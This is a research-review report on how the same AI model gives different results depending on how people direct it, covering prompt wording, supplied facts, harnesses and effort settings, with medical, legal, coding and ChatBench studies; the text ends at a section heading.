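# How human direction changes the results of the same AI model

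## What does it mean to say that the person, and not the model, made the difference?

People can get different results from the same AI model on the same problem. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes two participants in an Oxford trial who took the same written case of a bleed around the brain to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

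GPT-4o is a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces text in reply to what a person types. Such models, and related ones that produce images or computer code, now do part of the work in medicine, finance, law and programming. A person usually sets the task and decides what to do with the answer. Researchers in several fields have studied how much that person changes the result. Computer scientists vary the wording of requests, economists give an AI tool to some workers and not to others, and medical researchers test doctors with and without AI help. The oldest evidence comes from chess, where some players have consulted chess engines (programs that choose moves without human help) during their games.

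Bean and colleagues cite the headache case as an example of the model responding inconsistently to similar messages, but it could equally be an example of a user leaving out a telling symptom. Some of the difference between the two conversations may also be due to chance, because a language model can give different replies to identical text.

### Model, system and direction

A *model* is the trained AI itself. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found the existing definitions unclear and inconsistent. They define a model as trained parameters plus architecture, meaning the numbers that training produces and the structure of the network that uses them. An *AI system* is the model together with the other parts of a working product, including an interface for inputs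 and outputs. The EU's AI Act makes much the same distinction in recital 97, which says a model becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. On that basis, the European Commission counts a typical AI agent, a program that carries out many steps between human messages, as a system that contains a model.

Anyone comparing people who use the same model also has to check that the rest of the system is the same. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) explain in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* that the programming interface for OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 by default sent each request to GPT-4 for rewriting before the image model received it, without showing users. If one person used that interface and another person's words reached the image model unaltered, a difference between their pictures would be poor evidence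 about either person, because they used different systems even though the image model was the same.

A *prompt* is the text a person gives a model to act on. *Direction* is broader and covers everything a person contributes around a fixed model. A person can act at roughly five points.

- Choosing the task to hand over. Some participants in the Oxford trial asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and so narrowed the range of possible answers.
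- Wording the request, which includes stating the goal, the format and the intended audience, or giving an example of a good answer.
- Supplying facts, such as how quickly a headache began.
- Following up, by adding a detail, asking for the reasoning or objecting to a mistake.
- Accepting or rejecting the answer. A correct diagnosis on the screen does no good if the reader passes over it.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) sorts similar behaviours under three headings from the professors Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller: "delegation" (dividing the work between person and AI), "description" (communicating what the person wants) and "discernment" (evaluating the AI's output). Only 11 of the 24 behaviours in the full scheme are visible in a chat. For example, a user who checks a claim in a textbook and drops it without telling the model has directed the model's work, but the transcript doesn't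 show this.

### The effect of direction as a difference

Y(m, h, t) is the result of model m under direction h on task t. Y can be any score, such as the share of correct diagnoses, how closely a picture matches its target, or the return on a portfolio. The task t is the overall problem on which the researcher scores the result, for example deciding what a patient should do next. The smaller jobs that a person carves out of it for the model are part of h. Keeping t separate from h prevents someone who picked an easier problem from looking like a better director.

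The effect of changing the direction from h₁ to h₂ is then

Y(m, h₂, t) − Y(m, h₁, t),

with the same m and the same t on both sides. The effect of changing the model is Y(m₂, h, t) − Y(m₁, h, t), with the direction fixed. This way of writing effects is the potential-outcomes approach, whose standard textbook is Hernán and Robins's *Causal Inference* (2020). A causal effect, in this approach, is a difference between two outcomes for the same individual, one with the treatment and one without. The teaching notes *A Definition of Causal Effect*, from UC Davis, use a patient called Zeus, who would die within five years if he had a heart transplant and survive if he did not. The trouble is that nobody can watch both of Zeus's futures.

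The same problem arises with people who direct an AI, since a person who has seen the answer cannot come to the task fresh a second time. Prompts are easier to compare because a researcher can give one model the same task twice, once with each prompt, in separate conversations with no shared memory. Results still vary from run to run, so Y has to be an average over many runs. Jahani and colleagues, for instance, generated ten images from every prompt and averaged the scores.

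Model and direction can also interact, which means that the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose that an office scores its AI-written reports out of 100 (the numbers are invented):

| | Plain request | Careful request |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50 | 70 |
| Newer model | 75 | 80 |

Careful requests raise the office's score by 20 points with the older model and by 5 with the newer one. Suppose the office adopts careful requests and the newer model together, and its score rises from 50 to 80. If the new model is counted first, it accounts for 25 points of the 30-point gain and the staff's better requests for 5, a sixth of the total. If the better requests are counted first, they account for 20 points, two thirds of the total. Both calculations are correct, because when the two changes interact, the person's share of the gain depends on which change is counted first.

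Jahani and colleagues divide the improvement that follows a model upgrade into two parts, counting the model's part first. The "model effect" is the gain when users keep prompting as they did before, and the "prompting effect" is whatever users add by adapting. To separate the two effects, they ran prompts written for an older model on a newer one, a procedure known as replay. Their theoretical sketch assumes that the model's and the user's contributions interact. It defines quality as Q = 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's capacity, s the user's skill and x the user's effort. Because the three are multiplied together, a user who makes no effort gets a quality of zero from any model. They chose this assumption to generate predictions, and the formula alone is not evidence that real models behave this way.

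Interaction also helps explain the headache case. Both people used GPT-4o, so any difference in the advice that wasn't due to luck came from what they typed. But a model that always asked how a severe headache began might have led them both to the same advice. Leaving out that detail mattered with GPT-4o but might not have with another model, so "the user made the difference" and "the model was inconsistent" can both be true.

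### Human alone, AI alone and joint

Many studies compare people who have AI with some alternative, without varying how those people direct it. A full comparison needs three conditions: the human alone, the AI alone, and the two together (joint). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a review that includes only papers reporting all three. The joint result can then be compared with the human's result and with the AI's.

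*Uplift* = joint − human alone

*Synergy* = joint − the better of human alone and AI alone

Suppose that people alone answer 70% of questions correctly, the AI alone answers 80%, and people using the AI answer 76%. Uplift is 76 − 70 = 6 points, and synergy is 76 − 80 = −4 points. Newspapers could therefore report the same experiment as evidence that AI improves human judgement or that human involvement makes AI worse.

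Real results separate in the same way. Vaccaro and colleagues cite two tasks from experiments with the same design:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Joint | Uplift | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70% | 80% | 76% | +6 | −4 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

The hotel reviews have the largest uplift in the table but a negative synergy. The right figure depends on the decision. Vaccaro and colleagues, who call uplift "human augmentation", note that it is useful where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation and a person has to decide. Where full automation is allowed, an employer could use either the person or the model alone, so the relevant figure is synergy, which compares the combination with the better of the two.

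People could reach a joint score of 76% without any sense of which answers were right. If they adopted the AI's answer on 60% of the questions and kept their own on the rest, they would score 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 = 76. Mixing answers blindly always gives a score between the two solo scores, so it can't produce synergy. People can do better than either solo score by choosing well between the two answers. If the person's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, at least one of them would be right on 94% of the questions (100% minus 30% of 20%), and someone who always chose the right answer when either had it would score 94%. Conversation might raise the score further by leading the pair to answers that neither had at the start.

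"AI alone" is a slightly misleading name, because somebody always writes the prompt. For this condition, Bean and colleagues gave each model the full text of the medical case and asked the scoring questions directly. Joint minus AI alone is therefore an effect of direction as defined by the formula above, because it compares the participants' way of using the model with the researchers'. In the invented example, this difference is −4 points and equals synergy, because the AI is the stronger of the two. For the bird images, the difference is 17 points but synergy is only 9, because its baseline is the stronger human score. Uplift compares people's results with and without the model, so it measures how much access to the AI helped and cannot by itself separate good direction from bad.

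Other papers don't always use "synergy" and "uplift" as this report does. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition of synergy, a combined performance above what either party achieves alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) uses the word for gains that come from the joint process itself. The benchmark it labels "AI synergy", 24 percentage points for GPT-4o, is a gain over the human alone, so by the subtraction above it is uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because it presupposes improvement, and prefers the neutral "treatment effect". The objection is fair, and uplift has to be read as a quantity that can be zero or negative. It is also usually an average, so an uplift of 6 points could mean that half the people gained 20 and the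 other half lost 8.

### Confounding, random assignment and confidence intervals

Suppose everyone at a firm uses the same model, and the employees who write the longest prompts get the best reports from it. Those employees may also know their subject better or have easier clients. This problem is called *confounding*, which means that the groups differ in something other than the factor under study, and that difference could produce the result on its own.

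*Random assignment* deals with this problem by letting chance decide who goes into which group, so that knowledge, motivation and everything else differ between the groups only by luck. This applies only to the comparison that the researcher randomised. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three models or to a group without one, which supports conclusions about access to those models. It doesn't support the same kind of conclusion about wording, because the two headache patients chose their own words. To test a way of asking, a researcher has to decide at random who uses it.

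Chance can still affect the estimate, and a *confidence interval* shows how large that effect could be. It is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that, at the usual 95% level, would capture the true effect in about 95% of many repetitions of the study (*Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*). The 95% describes the method, and *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists it as a misreading to say that one particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the truth. In the invented example, with 200 people in each group answering one question each, the 6-point uplift would have an interval from about −3 to 15, so the AI might not have helped at all. With 2,000 people in each group, the interval would run from about 3 to 9. Recruiting that many participants takes money and time. Running a prompt more times is cheap,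 but more runs on a single task narrow the interval for that task only.

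## How much do the wording and content of a prompt change the answer?

Prompt experiments change different parts of the text, which is why their results look contradictory. The patient with the terrible headache, for example, could add "please" or format her symptoms as a list, which would change only the form of her prompt. She could tell the model how to answer, by asking it to act as a neurologist or to reason step by step. Or she could add information about the problem itself, either a fact, such as that the pain came on suddenly, or an opinion, such as that she thinks it is a migraine.

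### Surface form

In 2023, trivial changes to a prompt's layout could ruin a result. For *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues varied the punctuation, spacing, capital letters and numbering of prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, while keeping the meaning the same. They tried ten layouts per task and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Larger models had such gaps too, and adding solved examples to the prompt did not remove them. A layout that worked well with one model often did not work well with another, so users could not have learned a set of good layouts to use with every model.

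Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, seem less sensitive to prompt changes. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on a small Nvidia model, compares three small reasoning models under prompts that differ in wording, level of detail, answer format and the position of the problem. The standard deviation of the scores, roughly the typical distance of one prompt's score from the average, ran from 0.3 to 1.9 points depending on the model and the test. The 1.9 isn't directly comparable to the 76, which is an extreme gap rather than a typical deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the gap between the best and worst of ten prompts is about three times the standard deviation, which gives gaps of about one to six points here, against the older median of 7.5. So the typical improvement is probably smaller than comparing 1.9 with 76 suggests. Extreme failures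 may have become rarer, but broad tests like these would tend to hide them in the average.

An average can also hide large effects on single questions. *Prompting Science Report 1*, from a group at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 198 PhD-level science questions from a test called GPQA Diamond, asking each question 100 times with each prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o got 4 percentage points more of the questions right in a majority of runs when ordered (95% confidence interval 0 to about 8), while GPT-4o mini did 6.6 points better when asked politely (2.0 to 11.1). When only questions answered correctly all 100 times were counted, the two wordings scored the same for GPT-4o and 1.5 points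 apart for GPT-4o mini.

On individual questions, however, GPT-4o's success rate differed by as much as 61 points in favour of one wording and 63 in favour of the other. Meincke and colleagues selected these as the largest of 198 gaps, which exaggerates them somewhat, but gaps of 60 points over 100 runs are far too big to be luck. The test settings may have contributed. The researchers set the model's "temperature" to zero, so it nearly always chose the most likely next word, and a small change in wording could switch most of the 100 runs from one answer to another. They could not explain why one wording worked better on a given question. A user who types "please" may therefore get a different answer from a colleague who doesn't, but neither has directed the model better, because neither could have known which wording to choose.

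Real messages differ by more than one word. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote medical cases to sound more emotional or more uncertain, or to change or remove the patient's gender. Five models then decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see someone in person, and whether they needed a test or referral. The researchers compared these decisions with the majority verdict of three physicians who judged the original text. GPT-4o agreed with that verdict 91.7% of the time on the originals and about 10 percentage points less on the emotional versions.

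Some rewrites may have changed the medical content as well as the tone, so Gourabathina and colleagues reanalyzed only the cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same after rewriting. Averaged over the four kinds of rewrite, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, while individual physicians gained 0.8. Selecting cases this way favors the physicians, but it doesn't explain the models' losses. None of the five models is recent. One of them, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-32B, lost 14.2 points, so reasoning before answering is not enough to keep tone from affecting a model's answers.

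### Instructions about how to answer

Popular advice is to give the model a role, such as "you are a world-class physicist". The fourth Prompting Science report tested this on six models with about 500 graduate-level questions. Expert roles brought no consistent gain in accuracy, according to the magazine Knowledge at Wharton, and matching a physics expert to physics questions made little difference. Bad roles had a larger effect. Telling the model to answer as a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six, and a model given the wrong kind of expertise sometimes declined to answer, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts. Roles still change the tone and presentation of an answer, which matters for tasks such as writing a letter or a lesson.

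Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, combined a role with a method. He gave eight reasoning models questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts. One simply asked for the answer. Another cast the model as an instructor with a perfect score and told it to identify premises, eliminate wrong answers one by one and confirm its choice. The last demanded a single letter and nothing else. Some of the results, in per cent correct:

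| Model | Questions | Plain question | Expert role and method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,037 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1,037 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 1,037 | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 77 | 53.2 | 59.7 | 70.1 |

A prompt can't add much to a score of 98.8%, so the top rows are weak evidence that prompts don't matter in general. The small DeepSeek model had much more room to improve, yet its three scores on the large set are within 1.5 points of each other. On the 77 questions of the most recent published test, the same model appeared to gain 17 points when told to give only a letter. That gain did not appear on the larger set, so someone who tested only the 77 questions could have published it as a prompting trick.

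Asking for a letter alone did no harm partly because these models reason before they write the visible answer. That also makes it harder to measure how much "think step by step" helps. Researchers usually subtract a model's score when told to answer directly from its score when told to reason first. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) noticed that many models write out their working even when told not to, so the "direct" answers already contain some of the reasoning. They compared two versions of the direct answer. In the "requested" version, they asked for the final answer without any working. In the "forced" version, they wrote the opening words of the answer themselves and cut the model off after at most 16 tokens (word pieces), which left no room to reason.

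Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, was tested with its reasoning mode off on 398 competition mathematics problems. Telling it to reason step by step added 2.7 points (1.5 to 3.9) compared with asking for the answer alone, and 16.0 points (12.5 to 19.5) compared with forcing it to give the answer alone. When only asked for the answer alone, the model still answered at length on 79% of the problems.

Both figures are correct. In the previous section's notation, h₂ is the same in both and h₁ differs. The 16.0 points are close to the full benefit this model gets from written reasoning, while the 2.7 points are the benefit a person adds by asking for it. The smaller figure is more relevant to somebody deciding whether to type "think step by step", since ordinary users don't cut replies off after a few words. Even that figure may overstate the benefit, because most people don't forbid the model to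 show its working either. When Ariel and colleagues left out any instruction about working, 29 smaller models answered school mathematics problems at length every time. The newest flagship models of three leading developers reason by default and no longer let the user switch reasoning off, so the instruction has even less to add.

Instructions can also reduce accuracy in ways a user would not foresee, even when they follow standard advice such as showing the model solved examples. When Ariel and colleagues placed five questions with answers but no working before a school mathematics problem and asked for the final answer, accuracy fell by 5.7 points on average. The share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, which suggests that the models copied the brevity of the examples and stopped working things out. When the models were forced to answer without any working, the same examples raised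 accuracy by 2.9 points.

In the first Wharton test, telling GPT-4o how to format its final answer made its answers more consistent without making its usual answer any better. When the prompt left out this instruction, the share of questions it got right all 100 times fell by 8.6 points, but the share it got right in a majority of runs hardly changed.

### Facts and opinions about the problem

The effects are much larger when a user tells the model something about the case. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured them with 61 Case Records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are published accounts of difficult cases and the reasoning that led to a diagnosis. They started with 78 records and dropped 17, mostly because the opening description alone wasn't enough to reach the diagnosis. From the rest,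 they kept the patient's history, test results and scans but removed the doctors' reasoning.

They ran eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, most of them at several reasoning settings, which made 21 variants in all. Each variant had to produce a ranked list of three to seven possible diagnoses and a list of next steps. It did so 20 times for each case in each of three conditions:

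- **Alone.** The model received only the case.
- **After an expert's reasoning.** The model also received a list of possible diagnoses, with the correct one among them, and the next steps that had led the doctors to it.
- **After misleading reasoning.** The researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the expert's list and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest, some of them dangerous.

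Whenever the prompt contained a clinician's reasoning, it also told the model not to mimic the clinician and to analyse the case independently. The main measure was inclusion, meaning that the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on the model's list. Changes are in percentage points, compared with the same variant alone:

| | Average of 21 variants | Least affected | Most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
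| After an expert's reasoning | +20.4 | +9.2 (Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning) | +44.2 (Qwen3-80B Instruct) |
| After misleading reasoning | −5.4 | +0.2 (Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning) | −29.8 (GPT-4o) |

The gain was statistically significant in all 21 variants, and the loss was significant in 14. On average, the same models on the same cases did 25.8 points better with the expert's notes than with the misleading ones. This difference is far bigger than any average effect of politeness or expert roles.

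That gap overstates how much better the models reasoned. The expert's list always contained the answer, so a model that copied it word for word would have scored 100%. The models certainly did some copying. In the median variant, the model's list shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's in 65.8% of runs when the model worked alone and in 93.5% after it had seen the expert's list. The expert's notes also made every variant more likely to rank the correct diagnosis first. Copying explains that less easily, because the correct diagnosis was only one of several on the list, but the expert's next steps included tests that confirm the diagnosis, which could have pointed to it. Lopez and colleagues concluded that their design can't distinguish better reasoning from repetition of the expert's input. A doctor who has already written down the correct diagnosis learns nothing new from seeing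 it on the model's list, though seeing it moved to the top could help.

The loss after misleading reasoning is easier to interpret, since there was no answer to copy. The test was also fairly mild, because the notes left out the right diagnosis without arguing for a wrong one, and the models still had the full case. Some models may also have been trained on the published cases, which would have helped them give the correct answer despite the notes, so models could be more vulnerable than this test showed.

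Clinicians rated how much harm each misleading next step could do. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal ones at least once in its 20 runs, while Gemini 3 Pro at high reasoning repeated 11.1%.

More reasoning reduced the loss for some models. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points after the misleading notes with reasoning off, but only between 1.7 and 4.4 at its higher reasoning settings. Qwen3 lost 11.7 points in its ordinary version and 3.9 in the version that reasons first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no such pattern and lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points whatever its reasoning budget.

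More reasoning made GPT-5 harder to mislead but also harder to correct. In a further experiment, a simulated clinician argued against the diagnosis a model had settled on. When GPT-5 was wrong and the clinician was right, it changed its diagnosis in 86.4% of cases at its most persuadable setting and 26.3% at its least persuadable. When GPT-5 was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, it kept its own in 54.3% and 93.8% of cases, respectively. GPT-4o changed its diagnosis in 100% of cases when the clinician was right and 97% when the clinician was wrong, so the quality of its final diagnosis depended almost entirely on the clinician.

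A short admission of doubt also helped. Lopez and colleagues placed a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's notes and tested it on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. When the notes were misleading, all three models again included the correct diagnosis at least about as often as they had alone, which for GPT-5 reversed a loss of about 10 points. They also kept the benefit of the expert's notes. Unlike "please", the statement gives the model information about how much weight the notes deserve. However, GPT-5 and Gemini improved little or not at all at ranking the correct diagnosis first, and GPT-5 still repeated many of the most dangerous next steps.

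A medical student scripted these clinicians' arguments and a doctor checked them, and they were tidier than what most people type. But when the researchers gave GPT-4o notes that 28 real clinicians had written on six other cases, it echoed them even more. No doctor acted on any of the lists, so the experiment measures how a person's input changes the model's answer, but not how that answer affects the doctor's decision.

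### Agent software and effort settings

The software around a model can also change its results, and the clearest tests of this come from programming. A coding agent is a model inside a *harness*, the software that supplies standing instructions and tools and controls how much of the earlier work the model still sees. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in three harnesses on real software repairs. They also reran the same combinations unchanged to see how much of any difference was due to chance.

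No harness was best across the models. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed whether the model passed on a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning one harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. A few pairings did differ. OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but trailed both other harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because OpenCode did not continue replies that had hit a length limit. Advice about which harness to use therefore applies only to a particular model, much as Sclar and colleagues found with layouts.

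A harness matters more when it controls what a model can remember. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) restricted a model to a window of about 20,000 tokens. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks when the harness kept the whole conversation in order, and 72 when the harness shortened old tool results and intervened if the work stalled. When memory is less limited, the harness may mainly affect how many tokens the model uses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three harnesses and attributes 0.3% of the variation in success to the harness, 2.7% to the model and 32% to the task. One of the models, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another. The model's share is small partly because all three models were strong, and including a weak one would have raised it.

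Effort settings control how much a model reasons or how long it works. In Ku's law test, turning thinking off lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 by up to 8 points, more than any of his prompts lowered either model's score. On the medical cases without clinician's notes, GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis 75.5% of the time with reasoning off and up to 82.5% with it on. Raising GPT-5.5 from medium to its "xHigh" setting increased its actions per coding task from 24.2 to 43.4, according to *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026). The number of actions doesn't measure how many problems a model solves, and failed runs in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* were typically longer than successful ones.

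The words, instructions, facts and opinions that a user types all count as human direction, whether or not they help. Standing instructions written by a hospital or a software company also count, but the credit or blame for those belongs to the organization. The harness and the effort setting are part of the AI system. Choosing them well can be a skill, which a study could measure by letting people choose. But if one doctor's GPT-5 includes the correct diagnosis in 82.5% of cases with reasoning switched on, and a colleague's does so in 75.5% with it off, the colleague could gain those seven percentage points by changing one setting, without learning to write a better prompt.

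## Are some people better than others at directing the same AI?

In most of the prompt experiments, researchers chose the wording themselves, so the results don't show whether some people direct the model better than others. Testing that requires many people using the same model and a measure of how well each of them does without it. For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected such data with multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a standard test for AI models. Riedl and Weidmann used the data to estimate how good people are at working with AI, separately from how good they are at answering the questions alone.

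Their analysis covers 667 people and 396 questions. Each person answered some questions alone, usually three, and then more with a chatbot, earning ten cents per correct answer. The chatbot ran on either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model from Meta, chosen at random. People alone got 55.5% of the questions right, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that access to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and access to Llama by 16, though the uncertainty ranges for the two overlap. The 32-point gap between the models shrank to about six points when people used them.

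The gains that Riedl and Weidmann call "synergy" are uplift. Synergy in the stricter sense is also 16 points for Llama, because Llama alone did worse than people alone. It is much smaller for GPT-4o. Adding the 24-point uplift to people's solo score of 55.5% gives about 80%, some 8 or 9 points above GPT-4o's own score. This estimate is rough because the 24 comes from a statistical model and the other figures are raw scores.

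### Solo ability and collaborative ability

Comparing people by their raw scores would be unfair, because they answered different questions and a few easy ones could make anyone look skilled. *Item response theory*, which exam designers use for the same problem, places people and questions on one scale. Every person has an ability, every question has a difficulty, and the gap between the two sets the chance of a correct answer:

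P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

If a person's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if ability is one log-odds unit above difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units above. Software then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers. A question that strong people miss gets a high difficulty, and a person who answers such questions correctly gets a high ability.

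Riedl and Weidmann give each person two abilities. Solo ability, θ (theta), applies when the person works alone, and collaborative ability, κ (kappa), applies when the person has the AI. Each question has a solo difficulty β and an adjustment γ for how much harder or easier it is with AI:

Alone: P(correct) depends on θ − β

With AI: P(correct) depends on κ − (β + γ)

Take two invented users and a question for which β and γ are both zero:

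| | θ | Chance alone | κ | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.0 | 73% | 1.2 | 77% |
| Ben | 0.0 | 50% | 1.8 | 86% |

Ana solves problems better on her own, but Ben does better when both use the AI. An employer who tested them without the AI for a job that uses it would pick Ana, even though Ben would get more questions right on the job.

If collaborative ability were just solo ability plus a fixed bonus from the AI, people would rank the same with and without it, and a statistical model would need only one ability per person. Riedl and Weidmann compared a one-ability model with a two-ability model on answers not used to fit them. The two-ability model predicted those answers better, by about five times the standard error of the difference. This doesn't prove that people's ranks change, because AI also cut the variance in ability by 59%, and a one-ability model may fit badly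 for that reason even if everyone keeps the same rank.

The correlation between θ and κ is more direct evidence, since compression alone would leave it close to 1. It was 0.34 in the full sample, but three solo questions are very few for judging anyone's ability, and the typical uncertainty about one person's θ was larger than the spread between people. Among participants who had answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.48 to 0.79.

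The correlation of 0.64 rests on better measurement than the 0.34, so it is the safer one to use. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other predicts, which is 41% for 0.64 and 12% for 0.34. Even with the higher figure, solo ability doesn't predict more than half of the variation in collaborative ability. This may slightly overstate how much the two abilities differ. When Riedl and Weidmann estimated solo ability twice, from separate sets of questions, the two estimates correlated at 0.82 (0.61 to 0.98), and that interval overlaps with the one for θ and κ. Still, the two-ability version also predicted better in this smaller group, by nearly three standard errors, so the abilities probably do differ, though less than the 0.34 suggests.

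The differences between people are large enough to matter in practice. Among people with equal solo ability, someone one standard deviation above average in collaborative ability had log-odds of success 0.65 higher, which would raise a 75% chance of a correct answer to about 85%. Solo ability still helped people who had the AI, but only about half as much as when they worked alone.

### Copying the model's answers

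A person could score well with AI by pasting in every question and copying the reply. To test whether copying explained the gains, Riedl and Weidmann separated out the questions the model usually got wrong by itself. People improved even on these, by 0.80 log-odds, which would take someone from 50% to 69%. On questions the model usually got right, they improved by 1.40, which would take someone from 50% to 80%. People who gained a lot on one kind of question also tended to gain a lot on the other.

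However, the researchers counted a question as one the model couldn't solve if the model answered it correctly in half or fewer of their test runs. The model could still have given the right answer in some of the conversations, so copying may account for part of the gain.

A further check partly avoids this problem. Some participants had to commit to a provisional answer before they consulted the chatbot, and in 1,395 cases either the person was right and the model usually wrong, or the reverse. If people chose blindly between the two, the rate at which they kept their own correct answers and the rate at which they switched to the model's correct answers would add up to 100%. Someone who never switched, for example, would have rates of 100% and 0%. The actual rates added up to 147%, so people had some sense of when to trust the model and when to trust themselves. Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed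 older data in which people received fixed AI advice and could not discuss it. On every question the AI got wrong, these people did worse than people working alone.

GPT-4o's users sometimes lost a correct answer. According to the fitted model, they would go from right to wrong on 8.6% of questions and from wrong to right on 29%. More than half of those losses would occur on questions GPT-4o could answer correctly, which suggests that bad advice isn't the only cause. Riedl and Weidmann report that none of the 667 people had a clearly negative expected gain from AI. But with about a dozen answers per person, the method pulls everyone's estimate towards the average, so it would be hard to detect a few people whom the AI made worse.

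### Working out what the model knows

*Theory of mind*, the capacity to work out what someone else knows and intends, predicts who does well in human teams, so Riedl and Weidmann suspected that people who collaborate well with AI also have more of it. They had GPT-4.1 score each person's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of it. Users would score highly if they mentioned being a beginner in physics, corrected a misunderstanding or asked whether the model could be wrong, and would get a low score if they typed "answer this question" without including the question.

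People with higher scores did better with AI, but the scores did not reliably predict how well people did alone. The evidence for this contrast is fairly weak. The estimated association with solo performance was 0.40 (−0.16 to 0.99), so a sizeable association is still possible. The additional association when people had AI was 0.65 (0.02 to 1.26), which barely excludes zero. A narrower measure, which ignored friendliness and counted only reasoning about what the model knew or could do, showed a clearer difference between working with AI and working alone, at 1.53 (0.48 to 2.57). But the broader score correlated only weakly (0.22) with the part of collaborative ability that solo ability doesn't predict, so most of that part has some other explanation.

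It is also unclear whether the scores measure theory of mind or just good prompts. A clear, complete message could earn a high score and a helpful reply even if its writer never thought about what the model knew. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge this, and point out that people tended to get better replies on the questions where they scored above their own usual level. Fixed traits such as education can't explain that pattern, but differences in how well a person wrote each prompt could.

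In the same analysis, replies were worse the further people's messages departed from the wording of the original question. Each question already contained everything the model needed, so rewriting it mostly risked leaving something out. Part of the skill may therefore simply be giving the model the whole problem, which one of the two headache patients failed to do.

### What the ChatBench data leave out

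Participants always answered questions alone before using the AI, so they might have improved through practice. Riedl and Weidmann could check this because some participants had been randomly assigned to answer a second set of questions alone before getting the AI. Those participants did slightly worse on the second set, apparently from fatigue, so the order probably made the AI's benefit look smaller than it was.

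A more serious limitation is that participants were given multiple-choice questions, so they did not have to decide which task to hand over, set a goal or judge a long piece of work. The scores also have a ceiling, which leaves strong solvers less room to gain and partly explains why the gap between people narrowed.

Both models date from 2024, and newer ones answer more questions of this kind correctly, which leaves users less to add. Riedl and Weidmann still expect collaborative ability to become more valuable as models improve, because in their data it helped slightly more on questions that the model was good at. That pattern comes from comparing questions given to the same model, for two old models, so testing the prediction would require a stronger model.

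Anand (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found a similar separation of skills in learning. He randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional materials. The model improved performance on average, and "AI Interaction Competence" (the ability to get useful output from the model, filter it and check it) predicted who improved most, while university grades and prior knowledge did not. Participants already had this competence when they joined the study, so some other trait of theirs could explain the link.

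### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

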